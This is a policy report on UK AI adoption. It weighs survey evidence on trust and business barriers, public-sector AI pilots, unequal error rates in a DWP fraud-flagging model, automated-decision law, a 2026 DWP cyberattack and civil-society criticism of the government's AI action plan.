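Distrust also makes people check AI's output. In DSIT's *AI Adoption Research*, 67% of businesses that used AI said that staff gave its output significant input or checking. This takes time and reduces what AI saves, so a firm that trusted its tools more might get more out of them. That could matter for growth. The UK government's *AI Adoption Plan* for the digital and technologies sector argues that productivity depends on how deeply firms build AI into their work, not on how many have adopted it. But less checking is an improvement only if the tools have become more accurate. If they haven't, distrust helps catch errors, and a campaign to raise trust would let more of them reach customers.

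Some people avoid AI because they distrust it. DSIT asked adults who had not recently used generative AI why not. The most common reason was a preference for doing things without it (44%), but 33% were worried about privacy or security and 31% about accuracy. Non-users were about two-fifths of adults. Paper forms omitted the question, but if the people who filled them in would have answered similarly, about one adult in seven avoids generative AI at least partly because of worries about privacy or security. A credible privacy law might persuade some of them to use it, but would do little to change the minds of people who simply prefer to do things without it.

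### Why firms hold back

Firms matter more than individual users for the government's hopes of growth, and most firms cite obstacles to adopting AI that have little to do with trust. *AI Adoption Research* surveyed 3,500 private businesses with at least five employees by telephone between 12 February and 2 May 2025. It asked those without AI, "Which factors, if any, prevent you from adopting AI in your organisation?" and asked those already using AI what had prevented them in the past.

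DSIT then asked how significant each barrier was. Ethical concerns ranked highest, with 80% of the businesses that had mentioned them calling them significant, and DSIT included this finding in its summary. But only 22% of businesses had mentioned them. Multiplying the two percentages gives a fairer ranking, shown in the last column.

| Barrier | Businesses that named it | Of those, called it significant | Share of all businesses (calculated) |
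|---|---|---|---|
| No use for AI identified | 71% | 62% | 44% |
| Limited skills or knowledge | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| Lack of tools or platforms | 48% | 64% | 31% |
| Unclear or uncertain regulation | 28% | 72% | 20% |
| Ethical concerns | 22% | 80% | 18% |
| Cost too high | 23% | 76% | 17% |

On this ranking, more than twice as many businesses were held back by having no use for AI as by ethical concerns. The Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2025) also found that practical problems were the most common in 2023, with difficulty identifying a use at 39%, cost at 21% and skills at 16%. In June 2026, 41% of businesses with at least ten employees told the ONS that nothing had prevented or delayed their adoption of AI in the last three months. Those that reported a problem mentioned expertise and cost more often than regulation or employees' concerns.

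However, DSIT's list of barriers included "ethical concerns" but nothing specific about privacy, security or wrong answers, which are the worries people usually have in mind when they say they distrust AI. In a YouGov poll of small and medium-sized firms, 49% of those not planning to use AI cited data privacy and security, and 19% cited ethics, according to the technology news site DIGIT. DSIT's survey therefore probably understates distrust. Its 100 follow-up interviews partly fill this gap. Data security and accuracy were the most common challenges businesses saw in using AI safely, but most said their concerns about trust had not prevented or delayed their use of AI.

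Distrust may also affect firms at a later stage than the ranking suggests, because a firm that sees no use for AI has no reason to ask whether it is safe. Among businesses that planned to adopt AI, 43% named unclear regulation as a barrier, compared with 28% overall. The survey included only 219 such businesses, representing 5% of the total, but better rules might influence them soonest.

Business groups describe something similar. *The Adoption Decade* (2026), which the CBI, an employers' organisation, wrote with the consultancy Oliver Wyman, calls the barriers practical, including uncertain regulatory routes, a shortage of confidence and skills, and an unclear business case. *Digital and AI adoption among UK SMEs*, based on a survey of 1,320 small and medium-sized firms, reports that cost, skills and "a need to see proof that it works" held them back. Assurance is supposed to provide that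 proof, so an assurance scheme could increase adoption among firms that have no strong feelings about AI but don't want to waste money.

### What regulation does to adoption

The ONS figures also show that AI adoption can grow substantially without an AI law. The share of businesses with at least ten employees that used AI rose from about 12% in September 2023 to about 35% in June 2026. It might have risen faster with better protection, and most of this use was shallow, since only 10% of the businesses using AI said they used it extensively.

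Heavy regulation also does not seem to stop firms from using AI. Finance is among the most closely regulated industries in Britain, and in DSIT's survey 21% of finance and real estate businesses used AI, compared with 16% of all businesses. Among businesses that named unclear regulation as a barrier, those in finance and real estate were more likely than others to call it significant. Banks have large budgets, plenty of data and staff who can work with it, so the higher figure does not show that regulation helped them.

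Complaints about regulation are often about uncertainty. When DSIT asked businesses what would help, their suggestions included clearer regulation and industry standards as well as funding and training. A law that settled who pays when an AI product fails might please them even if it was fairly strict. But it might also require a ten-person firm to write risk assessments it can't afford, so that lower use in small companies offset some of the gain in large ones. None of these surveys measures whether the gains would outweigh the losses. For a narrow law on frontier developers, both would probably be small, because a handful of companies would bear most of the cost and the law wouldn't change the mind of a shopkeeper who sees no use for AI.

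To find out whether protections cause people to use AI, researchers would have to vary the protections and measure use. They could offer the same tool to two random groups, tell only one group that an independent auditor had checked it, and count how many in each group used it and for what. This would be much better evidence than asking people what would make them comfortable. But it would measure the effect of being told about an audit, and a false claim would have the same effect until somebody exposed it. The notice could also reduce use by alerting people to dangers they had not thought about. And a large effect for one product would not show that a national law had the same effect, since most people would never read the law or know which products it covered.

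The argument that frontier accidents damage AI adoption generally needs different evidence, and some may arrive soon. Fieldwork for the official surveys finished before the AI agent incidents of July 2026 became public. If AI use falls in the next round, or rises more slowly in firms that followed the news, that would support the argument. If use keeps rising as before, ministers would need evidence from a worse accident to make their case.

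### Fintech and cyber security

Clifford wrote that regulation, safety and assurance can drive growth, citing Britain's cyber security industry and the success of its regulatory sandboxes for fintech start-ups.

A sandbox can make a financial start-up, and perhaps its investors, more confident, but customers' trust probably comes more from ordinary financial law. A company generally needs authorisation to offer financial services in Britain, and an unhappy customer can take many kinds of complaint to an ombudsman who can order compensation. The sandbox worked within binding rules, under a regulator that could keep a company out of the market. Frontier developers face nothing similar in Britain, so the example supports the business committee's position at least as well as the ministers'.

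DSIT's public survey gives some further support to the idea that regulated industries earn trust. Three-quarters of adults trusted banks and other financial institutions to keep their data safe, about twice as many as trusted big technology companies. 92% of internet users had banked online without help in the last three months. Banks have also had much longer to earn that trust, and they often refund stolen money, though partly because of regulation.

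Cyber security is a less useful example. If a retailer can be fined for losing its customers' records, it has a reason to buy protection, so regulation can create a market for companies that sell it. The business committee hopes that AI assurance will become an export industry in the same way. However, the cyber security industry may also grow because there are more attacks. Clifford's claim about adoption requires evidence that people shop or bank online more because of the industry, and its success doesn't show that by itself.

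### Whether the chosen measures would reassure anyone

The government's measures do not match the public's preferences very well. People said that laws, appeals and explanations would make them more comfortable with AI, but the government has mainly offered model testing, voluntary assurance and sandboxes. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, 88% thought it important that the government or regulators, not just private companies, have the power to stop the use of an AI product that poses a risk of serious harm. AISI has no such power over the models it tests.

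Ministers could reasonably answer that people don't follow the details of policy, and that good testing will earn trust over time by preventing accidents. But that is a slow and indirect way to win over someone who is worried about her medical records. Sandboxes may even reduce trust. Close monitoring of a trial might reassure patients, but they might be less reassured if they heard that regulators had suspended a rule to allow it.

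For some uses of AI, trust has hardly any influence on adoption. Only 18% of people knew that AI could help assess eligibility for welfare benefits, according to an Ada Lovelace Institute survey. When told about this use, 59% were concerned about it, up from 44% in 2022/23. But benefit claimants can't choose whether the state uses such a system, so the government could expand it without losing users. Claimants who distrust the system can complain to their MP, but only if they know it exists. The argument that growth will force ministers to protect people therefore doesn't hold for many of those who most need protection.

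### Protection for its own sake

The evidence partly supports the ministers' argument that safety and public trust increase the use of AI. Clear liability rules and proof that a product works would probably persuade some hesitant firms to adopt it, and better privacy might persuade some individuals. But the evidence does not support the government's January 2026 claim that safety is a precondition for adoption, because adoption has grown very quickly without the safeguards that most people say they want.

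Even if the argument is weak, people still need protection. A job applicant rejected by faulty software has suffered an injustice whether or not she goes on to use more AI. She would have the same claim to an explanation and a remedy if every employer already trusted the software. Most people seem to share this view. According to TechRound's *Public Don't Trust Tech Companies, Reports Find*, an Ada Lovelace Institute survey found that 91% of respondents believed AI systems should treat people fairly, and that people put fairness and safety ahead of economic gains or faster development when they had to choose. They might choose differently if slower growth reduced their own wages.

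A critic who defends protection only as a means to growth weakens her case for it. If a study showed that a right of appeal had no effect on adoption, she would have no reason to ask for one. She could also say little for benefit claimants, whose distrust does not reduce the number of users, and she could not object if ministers chose advertising over protection because it raised trust more cheaply. Her case for protection against loss of control of AI would depend on whether the public was worried about it, even though public worry does not affect the size of the danger.

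The economic case for protection avoids some of these problems when it does not depend on trust. If an AI agent shuts down a hospital's computers, the damage costs money to repair, so preventing it is worth paying for even if nobody's opinion of AI changes. This is a better argument for frontier safety than the one about adoption, but it measures people's losses in pounds, and a job applicant who is wrongly rejected may lose little money.

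A chancellor who has promised growth is more likely to listen to critics who use the language of growth. There is nothing wrong with giving a second reason for something that is right anyway, as the business committee did when it cited business confidence alongside protecting the public. But critics who say that protection is owed for its own sake have to admit that some of it will slow growth, and say how much growth they would give up for a right of appeal or a licence for frontier models. Ministers would have to say how much harm they would accept for faster growth, as the auditors and the peers have already asked them to do.

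## Fast adoption in public services and its safeguards

Ministers have more control over AI in public services than in the rest of the economy, and the people affected, such as benefit claimants at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), usually can't opt out. Clifford wanted the state to adopt AI quickly. He included a few checks in the action plan and otherwise relied on existing laws and guidance, though departments had been slow to follow some of them.

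### How the method works

Recommendations 31 to 42 of the plan, which the UK government published, set out scan, pilot, scale.

Scanning means matching what AI can do with the problems the government wants to solve. Clifford asked the government to appoint an AI lead for each of Starmer's five "missions", its long-term goals. A central team would track developments in AI, and officials would meet suppliers often enough to hear about new products early and explain what the state needed.

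At the pilot stage, a department builds or buys something small and tries it. Clifford wanted a common framework for deciding whether to build or buy, a team that could produce prototypes quickly, and a place to experiment with data and language models. He also wanted to pay AI specialists at least 75% of what they would earn in the private sector, and to speed up purchasing.

Scaling means expanding the pilots that worked. A few would get central funding and senior support so that they could be used nationwide. Departments would share software that can handle tens or hundreds of millions of interactions with citizens, and their systems would have to work together.

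The method offers some protection because Clifford's pilot stage includes "robust evaluation and publishing results", and only successful pilots are supposed to spread. A department that followed this advice could discover a faulty tool while it affected hundreds of people instead of millions, and other departments could read the results and avoid the same mistake. But he does not say who should decide whether a pilot has succeeded, or how many errors would make it fail. The benefits he mentions here for citizens are shorter waiting lists and less paperwork, and a tool could deliver both while treating some people unfairly.

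The UK government published its response the same day and marked all twelve recommendations "Agree". None of its answers mentions evaluation. Several commit DSIT only to scoping or exploring something, with an update due in autumn 2025.

### A cheap tool with costly mistakes

In recommendation 38, Clifford wanted departments to get small sums for pilots easily, through a process that "only layers bureaucratic controls as the investment-size gets larger". Ministers promised to "scope and understand options" for such a process.

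The idea is sensible for ordinary purchasing. A £30,000 experiment should not need the paperwork of a £30 million contract, and a start-up may run out of money while it fills in forms. But a tool's price measures the risk to public funds and is a poor guide to the risk to the people whose cases the tool affects.

Suppose a department pays £30,000 for a tool that ranks 100,000 benefit claims by likelihood of fraud, and investigators open the top 1,000. Suppose also that 600 of those claims are correct, and that officials suspend payment on one in ten of these while they check. Sixty people who have done nothing wrong then lose their income for weeks. The basic Universal Credit allowance for a single adult over 25 is only a little over £400 a month, so some of them would probably fall behind with their rent. Because the tool is cheap, it has to pass only light checks, while a £5 million system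 that tells people when their library is open would face much heavier ones.

The pilot's evaluators might miss the problem too. If the department measures how much fraud each investigator finds, a tool that is right 400 times in 1,000 could look excellent compared with random checks. Nobody would notice the 60 people unless the evaluators had planned in advance to look for them.

A better rule would scale checks to the harm a mistake could do, whatever the price. DSIT moved some way towards this when it told MPs that it was strengthening its spending controls (the central approvals for digital purchases) for high-risk uses of AI. But these controls apply only when a department asks to spend money. Gallagher wrote in *AI only works well if the foundations are strong* (2026) that AI now also reaches officials through ready-made tools and everyday software. A supplier could, for example, add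 a ranking feature to a product the department already has.

Clifford did not propose exempting small pilots from the general law, so the 60 claimants' protection depends mostly on rules outside the plan.

### Five safeguards outside the plan

| Safeguard | Who must comply | Does it bind? | What a wronged person can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection law, including impact assessments | Any organisation that decides how to use personal data | Yes, by statute | Complain to the Information Commissioner or sue for compensation |
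| Public sector equality duty | Public bodies, and private ones when they carry out public functions | Yes, by statute | Ask a court to review the decision, usually within three months |
| Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | Central departments and some of their associated bodies | By government policy, not by statute | Nothing directly, though a record may reveal that the tool exists |
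| AI Playbook | Officials, as guidance | No | Nothing directly |
| Human review | Organisations that take significant decisions with no meaningful human involvement | Yes for those decisions; otherwise by departmental policy | Ask for a person to intervene and contest the decision |

Under data protection law, an organisation must do an impact assessment before using personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk. Systematic profiling that affects someone's benefits would normally qualify. Officials have to describe what the tool does with the data, judge whether this is necessary and proportionate, and say how they will reduce the risks. The same rules apply to the £30,000 tool as to a £30 million one. But the department doesn't have to publish the assessment, and claimants who don't know about the tool are unlikely to request a copy.

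The Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality, but this equality duty does not guarantee an equal result. Courts have enforced it against public bodies' use of new technology. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, sued South Wales Police over its use of live facial recognition. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had breached the duty because it had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The judges also found fault with the force's data protection impact assessment. Bridges won a declaration that the police had acted unlawfully, but no money. He had the support of Liberty, a human rights organisation, which few benefit claimants could count on.

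The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a form in which a public body explains how and why it uses an algorithmic tool, and the government publishes the completed records online. Murray (2026), then a minister at DSIT, told Parliament in *Government Departments* that it covers tools that "significantly influence decisions or interact with the public". Central departments have to use it. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* only encourages the wider public sector, including most councils, schools and police forces, to do so. It also allows exemptions, and a department might well argue that a detailed record of a fraud tool would help fraudsters.

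The government published the AI Playbook in February 2025. It gives officials ten principles, including keeping meaningful human control at the right stages. A claimant cannot sue a department for ignoring the Playbook, but might cite it as evidence of what a careful department would have done.

Human review protects people only if the reviewer has the time, information and authority to disagree with the software. A caseworker who sees "high risk" beside a name may look harder for something wrong, and one with a long queue may simply accept the score.

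Benefit claimants also have an older remedy, which is to ask DWP to reconsider a decision and then appeal to an independent tribunal, whether or not software played a part. For someone whose benefit has stopped permanently, this is probably more useful than anything in the table. But it generally does not cover decisions to investigate a claim or to suspend payment during the investigation, which are the decisions that harm the 60 people in the example.

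### Automated decisions since the 2025 Act

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the rules on fully automated decisions. The new rules came into force in February 2026.

Under the old law, an organisation could make a fully automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects only if the decision was necessary for a contract, another law authorised it, or the person gave explicit consent. The Act mostly removes this restriction. An organisation may now make such decisions on almost any lawful basis if it tells the person about the decision, lets them put their case, and gives them a way to obtain human intervention and contest the result.

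The Act keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health, ethnicity or religion. An organisation needs either the person's explicit consent or a substantial public interest, and in the second case the decision must also be necessary for a contract, or required or permitted by law. Nearly every disability benefit claim contains health information, so the Act may affect DWP less than it affects a bank or an online shop.

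A decision counts as automated only if no human is meaningfully involved, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The Act's safeguards do not apply if a caseworker reads the whole file, phones the claimant and is free to clear her, because a person has then taken the decision. The safeguards probably do apply if he approves 200 suspensions a day based on a score. The claimant would find it hard to learn which had happened. She might also have to show that her selection for investigation was itself a significant decision rather than a step towards one.

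MPs on the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, had asked DSIT whether citizens could challenge AI-assisted decisions. DSIT pointed to the provisions on redress in the bill that became this Act. Its answer was accurate but left out that people already had rights to human review under the old law, and that the bill also made automated decisions lawful in more situations. The provisions on redress also do not cover decisions that software only assists, and DWP says its fraud tools are used only in this way.

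### What MPs and auditors found

In March 2025, two months after the action plan, the Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* reported that AI was not yet widely used. A National Audit Office survey of 87 government bodies, published a year earlier, had found that 37% had deployed AI and 70% were piloting or planning it. The committee saw little evidence that any of this had succeeded at scale.

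They also found that DSIT had no systematic way of collecting and sharing lessons from pilots. This weakened the main protection in Clifford's method, because a published evaluation prevents a second failure only if the next department reads it. DSIT was piloting an AI Knowledge Hub to collect good practice, as Clifford had recommended, and the government's Evaluation Taskforce had issued guidance on measuring the effects of AI tools.

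The committee was especially worried about old computer systems. In 2024, DSIT classed 28% of central government's systems as "legacy", which includes, for example, systems that the supplier no longer supports or that nobody can update. Of the 72 highest-risk systems, 21 still had no funding for repairs.

On transparency, MPs thought that slow progress was putting public trust at risk. In March 2024 the National Audit Office had found that only 8 of 32 organisations "always or usually" complied with the transparency standard, as Computer Weekly reported, and the public register had just seven records. The number has grown a good deal since then:

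- 33 records in January 2025, by the committee's count.
- 59 in May 2025, according to Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), an official blog post.
- 125 by April 2026, according to the OECD's *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*.
- 136 from 73 public bodies in an undated outside count, Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus*.

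The government promised to publish, by the end of 2025, a record for every relevant tool that departments had identified by March of that year, and according to the OECD page it did. This is progress on one of the committee's main complaints. But the promise did not cover the public bodies attached to departments, or tools that departments adopted later or overlooked. There is no published count of the tools that should have a record, so nobody outside government can work out what share is missing. In February 2026 Murray told Parliament that departments were deploying "a growing number" of AI tools, so the register must grow to stay as complete as it was.

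The gap is widest in local government. DSIT told the committee that it was "particularly keen to move early" there because councils could do so much to improve people's lives, but councils don't have to publish records under the standard.

Publishing more records may not produce more trust. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports that in March 2026 officials analysed published records to see how well these increased public understanding and trust. Analysing the records can show whether they are clear, but to learn whether they change anyone's opinion, researchers would have to show them to people and ask.

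DSIT was late with several of the committee's other requests. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026) summarises a letter of 18 May 2026 in which the department's most senior official moved the deadline for an AI procurement framework from January to September. The official also moved two deadlines on old technology from January to autumn, one for measuring its costs and one for tracking the money meant to repair it. The department had finished its update on digital skills. It also said that its existing system for buying AI now gave access to 598 suppliers, about 85% of them small or medium-sized firms. The committee's chair replied within a month, as the Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Chair to the Permanent Secretary* (2026) records.

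Burnham abolished DSIT before the new deadlines arrived. In 2025 the committee had cited the auditors' concern that the Cabinet Office and DSIT shared responsibility for AI in government without clear lines of accountability, and had welcomed the decision to unite the digital teams in DSIT. Burnham separated them again, placing AI adoption under the Cabinet Office and the Government Digital Service under the culture department. The new arrangement may work, but it recreated a division the auditors had criticised, when the work was already behind schedule.

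The National Audit Office (NAO) was itself preparing for much wider use of AI. Its *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026), published in May, is for the committees that oversee risk inside public bodies. *The NAO's AI Strategy* (2026), published in August, promised to support well-managed innovation, challenge poor value for money and help to ensure safe, ethical and transparent adoption. It warned that AI brings "new and, in some cases, heightened risks". Both documents mainly cover what organisations and auditors should do in future, so neither shows how well departments have followed the rules.

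### What the pilots measured

The government has published some evaluations of its pilots, as Clifford asked. The largest covered Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. The Government Digital Service gave it to 20,000 civil servants for the last three months of 2024 and reported in June 2025 that users saved an average of 26 minutes a day. That is about 6% of a working day, whereas Clifford said AI assistants could free "up to 20%" of employees' time.

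The 26 minutes came from users' own estimates, and the trial had no comparison group working without Copilot. People who enjoy a new tool may overestimate how much time it saves them. The trial also could not measure what staff did with the extra time, or whether the public got faster or better service as a result.

The business department evaluated Copilot separately over the same three months, using 1,000 licences that went mostly to volunteers. Its findings, published in August 2025, were more mixed. The evaluators asked users to keep diaries of their work and watched some users and non-users do the same tasks. The Copilot users summarised reports faster and better. They made presentation slides about seven minutes faster but to a lower standard, and their spreadsheet analysis was slower and less accurate. In the diaries, however, users had reported that Copilot saved them time on data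 analysis. This is a good reason to distrust the 26-minute figure, which also relied on self-reports.

Even so, 72% of users were satisfied or very satisfied with Copilot. The evaluators found no robust evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive. They could not rule out an effect, because volunteers are not typical staff, few people did the observed tasks, and three months may be too short to learn a new way of working.

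In 2025 the Scottish Government tested Consult, a tool that sorts responses to government consultations, on more than 2,000 responses about regulating cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers, and officials checked the results. The UK government reported that Consult found nearly the same themes as the officials. Comparing the tool with trained people is a more reliable test than asking users how they feel about it. But close agreement on the main themes does not show that Consult would detect an unusual objection from three people, which may be the most important thing in a consultation.

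All of these trials tested software that helps officials with office work. An official can correct a bad summary, and the mistake may never affect the public. None of the trials measured whether a tool made more mistakes about some groups of people than others, so their results are little help in judging a tool that ranks benefit claims.

### Unequal errors in benefit checks

DWP did measure this for one of its tools, a machine-learning model that flags requests for Universal Credit advances that may be fraudulent. These advances are loans for applicants to live on until their first payment arrives. In February 2024 the department's officials tested the model for fairness and found a "statistically significant outcome disparity" connected with age, disability, marital status and nationality. The model wrongly flagged people from some groups more often than others.

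The public learned of this ten months later, when the Guardian reported on documents that the Public Law Project, a legal charity, had obtained through a freedom of information request. The department had redacted parts of the documents, including which age groups fared worse. It had not tested for differences by race, sex, sexual orientation or religion.

DWP replied that the tool did not replace human judgement and that a caseworker would always look at all the available information before deciding. In its own assessment, it had concluded that the results raised no immediate concerns about discrimination or unfair treatment, and that using the model remained reasonable and proportionate.

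A careful caseworker can clear someone the model wrongly flagged, so the final decisions may be much fairer than the flags. But the extra check takes time, and people who ask for an advance often need the money for food that week. If the model wrongly flags one group more often, its members will wait longer on average even if every caseworker treats them fairly. However, a disparity does not prove unlawful discrimination, because a court would also consider whether DWP could justify it.

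The safeguards partly worked in this case. DWP ran a fairness test without outside compulsion, and the test found a problem. But the department did not tell the affected claimants, and it treated human review as a reason to keep using the model.

### The cost of waiting

The government argues that it should adopt AI quickly because slow public services already harm people. In his foreword to the response, Starmer wrote that AI could cut NHS waiting lists by scheduling appointments better, help doctors detect disease earlier and give frontline staff more time with the public. Patients in England were waiting for about 7.5 million treatments when the plan came out. Clifford noted that some teachers spent more than 15 hours a week on marking and planning lessons. He also praised a £21 million fund for AI diagnostic tools, which went to networks covering 66 NHS trusts, and said it was significantly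 speeding up the tools' spread.

Delaying a useful tool can harm people, which critics of fast adoption sometimes forget. If a hospital tool would give 10,000 patients a month their correct scan results a week earlier, three more months of testing would make 30,000 patients wait an extra week. A few of them may have a cancer that grows in the meantime, and nobody will attribute that harm to excessive caution. Extra testing is therefore worthwhile only if it is likely to find a fault serious enough to outweigh the harm from waiting.

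Long waiting lists are a good reason to adopt AI quickly for hospital appointments, but the same argument is weak for benefit investigations. The patients who would bear the risk of a faulty scan tool would also gain from a good one. A fraud tool mainly benefits taxpayers, while its mistakes harm honest claimants. DWP overpaid about £9.5 billion in benefits in 2024–25 through fraud and error, but if fraud is caught a few months late, the Treasury can recover some of the money, whereas a family that loses its income may lose its home.

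Safeguards also do not appear to be the main cause of delay, since abolishing impact assessments would not replace old computers or fill empty posts. Of the bodies in the auditors' survey, 70% had difficulty recruiting and keeping staff with AI skills, and 62% named access to good data as a barrier. In 2024 around half of the digital and data jobs that the civil service advertised went unfilled. A senior technical specialist could earn about £30,000 a year more in the private sector. *Cabinet Office and HM Treasury urged to ‘up their game’* (Dunton, 2026) reports that the Treasury expects digital change and AI to save £45 billion a year, and that the auditors said in July 2026 that this would take better workforce planning.

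### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

DWP detected an intrusion on the night of 26 November 2026 and took a range of online services down as a precaution. Two days later, it confirmed that the cause was a deliberate attack (Pylas, 2026, *U.K.’s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack*). The Universal Credit website came back on 2 December, but people making new claims still could not verify their identity online and had to phone or visit a Jobcentre (LBC, *Universal Credit system back online after cyber attack*). About 8.4 million people receive the benefit.

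The Department for Work and Pensions found no evidence that it had lost customers' data. It kept making about 2.5 million payments a day, worth some £1.3 billion. In *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services*, the department promised not to punish claimants who missed appointments or could not report a change of circumstances because of the attack, and to backdate delayed claims where appropriate.

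While the investigation was still going on, Burnham claimed that the attackers had used AI tools, citing "the speed and nature of the activity", according to LBC. He may well be right, since the National Cyber Security Centre had warned earlier in the month that criminals and states were using AI more. But fast, automated attacks existed before modern AI, and the government has not published the evidence.

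Even if Burnham is right, the attack is weak evidence about whether DWP was wise to adopt AI, because criminals can use AI against a department that has none. No published evidence suggests that the attackers got in through one of DWP's own AI tools, or that a tool malfunctioned. Refusing to adopt AI might have left the department easier to attack, because the government's pilots of frontier AI in cyber defence had already helped to fix weaknesses in its systems.

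The attack does show how much claimants depend on systems that can suddenly stop working. Phone lines and Jobcentres kept urgent help available, so a department that used AI to replace their staff would be less resilient to another attack.

Old technology may have made the shutdown worse. Trevor Dearing of Illumio, which sells products that limit the spread of cyber attacks, told ITPro that public networks are so large, interconnected and full of legacy systems that officials often cannot tell how far an attacker has got, so "the only safe option is to pull the plug" (ITPro's *DWP cyber attack*). He was speaking about public networks in general, and no official has said that an old system let the attackers in. But DSIT had told the Public Accounts Committee more than a year earlier that legacy systems were an obstacle to AI and a security weakness, and that fixing them was urgent. Ministers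 therefore had good reason to fix them before the attack, whether or not they wanted more AI.

Wider adoption could create new security weaknesses. An attacker would gain little from a chatbot that answers general questions about pensions, but an AI agent with permission to change claimants' bank details would be a very attractive target. The impact assessment for such an agent would have to cover security as well as fairness, especially since the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill may not apply to government services.

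## Criticism from civil-society and digital-rights groups

The Public Law Project exposed unequal errors in one DWP tool. Other privacy, equality and human rights groups have criticised the government's approach to AI more broadly. Between them, they object that ministers describe AI's gains without saying who bears the losses, seek personal data without adequate consent, rely on a few companies, give affected people little say, and leave those harmed without a clear remedy.

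The Open Data Institute (ODI), a non-profit that promotes the responsible use of data, gave its views to Clifford's review in summer 2024. Its early response to the resulting action plan, *Can the AI Opportunities Action Plan deliver*, welcomed much of the plan and called it ambitious, but pointed out gaps. Others were harsher. According to a UK Parliament transcript of 29 October 2025, a witness told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the plan contained "little action on mitigating AI risks and no mention of human rights".

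The witness was right about the wording, but Clifford does mention public trust, privacy and marginalised groups. A fair assessment therefore depends on what each mention obliges anyone to do.

### Who bears the losses

Clifford estimates the gains from AI at £400 billion by 2030 but gives no figure for the losses. His examples of AI's benefits in the plan, which the UK government published, include threat detection "already being responsibly deployed by police forces across the country". He gives no evidence that the police use it responsibly and does not discuss what happens to someone the software wrongly flags.

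He does accept that AI will replace some jobs, notes that women are only 22% of people working in AI and data science, and hopes that wider adoption will narrow regional gaps. These passages are about who gets work and income from AI, while the rights groups also worry about who suffers from its mistakes. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* describes the risks as particularly acute for communities that already face disadvantage, including Black and minority ethnic people.

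A tool can reduce errors overall and still make some people worse off. Suppose officials wrongly refuse 500 applications a year, 100 of them from disabled people. With a new tool, they wrongly refuse only 300, but 200 of those are from disabled people. Wrongful refusals have fallen by 40% overall but doubled for disabled applicants, and a department that measured only overall accuracy would miss that increase.

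In his foreword to the plan, Kyle wrote that people's prosperity and the performance of public services depend on economic growth. That is a good reason to want growth, since a richer state can afford better hospitals. But growth does not help the disabled applicants in the example, who need somebody to notice the pattern and correct the refusals.

Clifford mentions "the interests of marginalised groups" in his passage on regulation, but none of his recommendations on public services requires public bodies to test a tool for unequal errors, publish the results or stop using it. Public bodies already had an equality duty under the Equality Act. A month after publishing the plan, Kyle removed bias from AISI's remit.

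### Personal and health data

In recommendations 7 to 13, Clifford treats data as a raw material for AI. He wants the government to use its planned National Data Library to make at least five valuable public data sets available to researchers and companies. The government would also collect new data in strategically important fields, and offer some researchers and start-ups both data and computing power. The campaign group Privacy International's central objection to such policies, given in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, is that AI motivates organisations to process vast amounts of personal data.

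Clifford does not name NHS records in these recommendations, but he suggests building on British strengths in recognising disease and predicting health outcomes. His model is UK Biobank, a medical research database whose participants volunteered and gave their consent. He does not say whether the government would ask for consent from the people whose records went into the library. He credits the EU with a copyright system that lets rights holders "have control over the use of content they produce", but he proposes nothing similar for patients.

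Clifford does say that officials should weigh privacy, ethics, data protection and public trust when they choose data sets. For very sensitive information, he suggests using synthetic data instead, which are artificial records that keep the statistical patterns of real ones. ODI thought the plan broadly matched its own proposals for the library, which included trusted research environments. These are secure systems in which approved researchers can analyse records without taking copies away.

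Such precautions matter because removing names does not always hide people's identities. The human rights committee warned that AI makes it easier to identify people from apparently anonymous data, especially if someone combines several data sets, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. For example, a medical record without a name might still describe a 43-year-old woman with a rare disease in a small town, and an old newspaper story about her fundraising could identify her.

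Ministers rely mainly on existing data protection law, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces it, has given this approach some support. In the ICO's *Statement in response to AI Action Plan* (2025), Stephen Almond, its executive director for regulatory risk, called data protection essential to the opportunity AI offers and to public trust. The ICO later told the human rights committee that AI's challenges to privacy were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation".

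This answers concerns about security better than concerns about consent. Data protection law often lets a public body use personal data without consent if it needs the data for an official task, and the law does not apply to truly anonymous data. Patients in England can refuse to let the NHS use their confidential information for research and planning, but the refusal generally does not cover anonymised records. A patient may therefore have no say over a lawful use of her data.

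The critics object partly to the law itself, so assuring them that the library will obey it does not resolve their complaint. Most of the objection would disappear if the government built the library so that researchers could use the records only inside a secure system and patients could opt out. Clifford asks officials only to consider privacy, and the enforceable duties all come from elsewhere.

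### Dependence on a few companies

The Open Rights Group (2026), which campaigns on privacy and free speech online, published *AI and the Public Sector* in August. In the paper, Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2026) proposes a human rights approach to AI. The foreword warns that Britain risks putting "dependency on foreign private capital" ahead of the public interest. It adds that ministers were meeting the big technology companies but did not seem to be discussing what public bodies should require before adopting the companies' systems.

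Critics can cite parts of the action plan. Clifford wants Britain to be the best state partner for frontier companies, and he expects that publicly controlled computing power will "almost certainly" be the smallest part of the country's supply. Private companies in Britain and partners abroad would provide the rest.

But Clifford shares some of the critics' worries. He wants public supercomputers to use several hardware suppliers so that the state is not locked in to one. He also wants systems that work together and national tenders that encourage new entrants. The government has gone further by investing in British companies through Sovereign AI.

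Such investment affects who owns the suppliers, but the foreword also addresses the terms on which the state buys from them. It calls for transparent procurement decisions, support for competition, and an end to outsourcing the country's digital future to systems it does not control. Whether a supplier is British or American makes little difference if a council cannot find out why its software ranks one family below another on the housing list.

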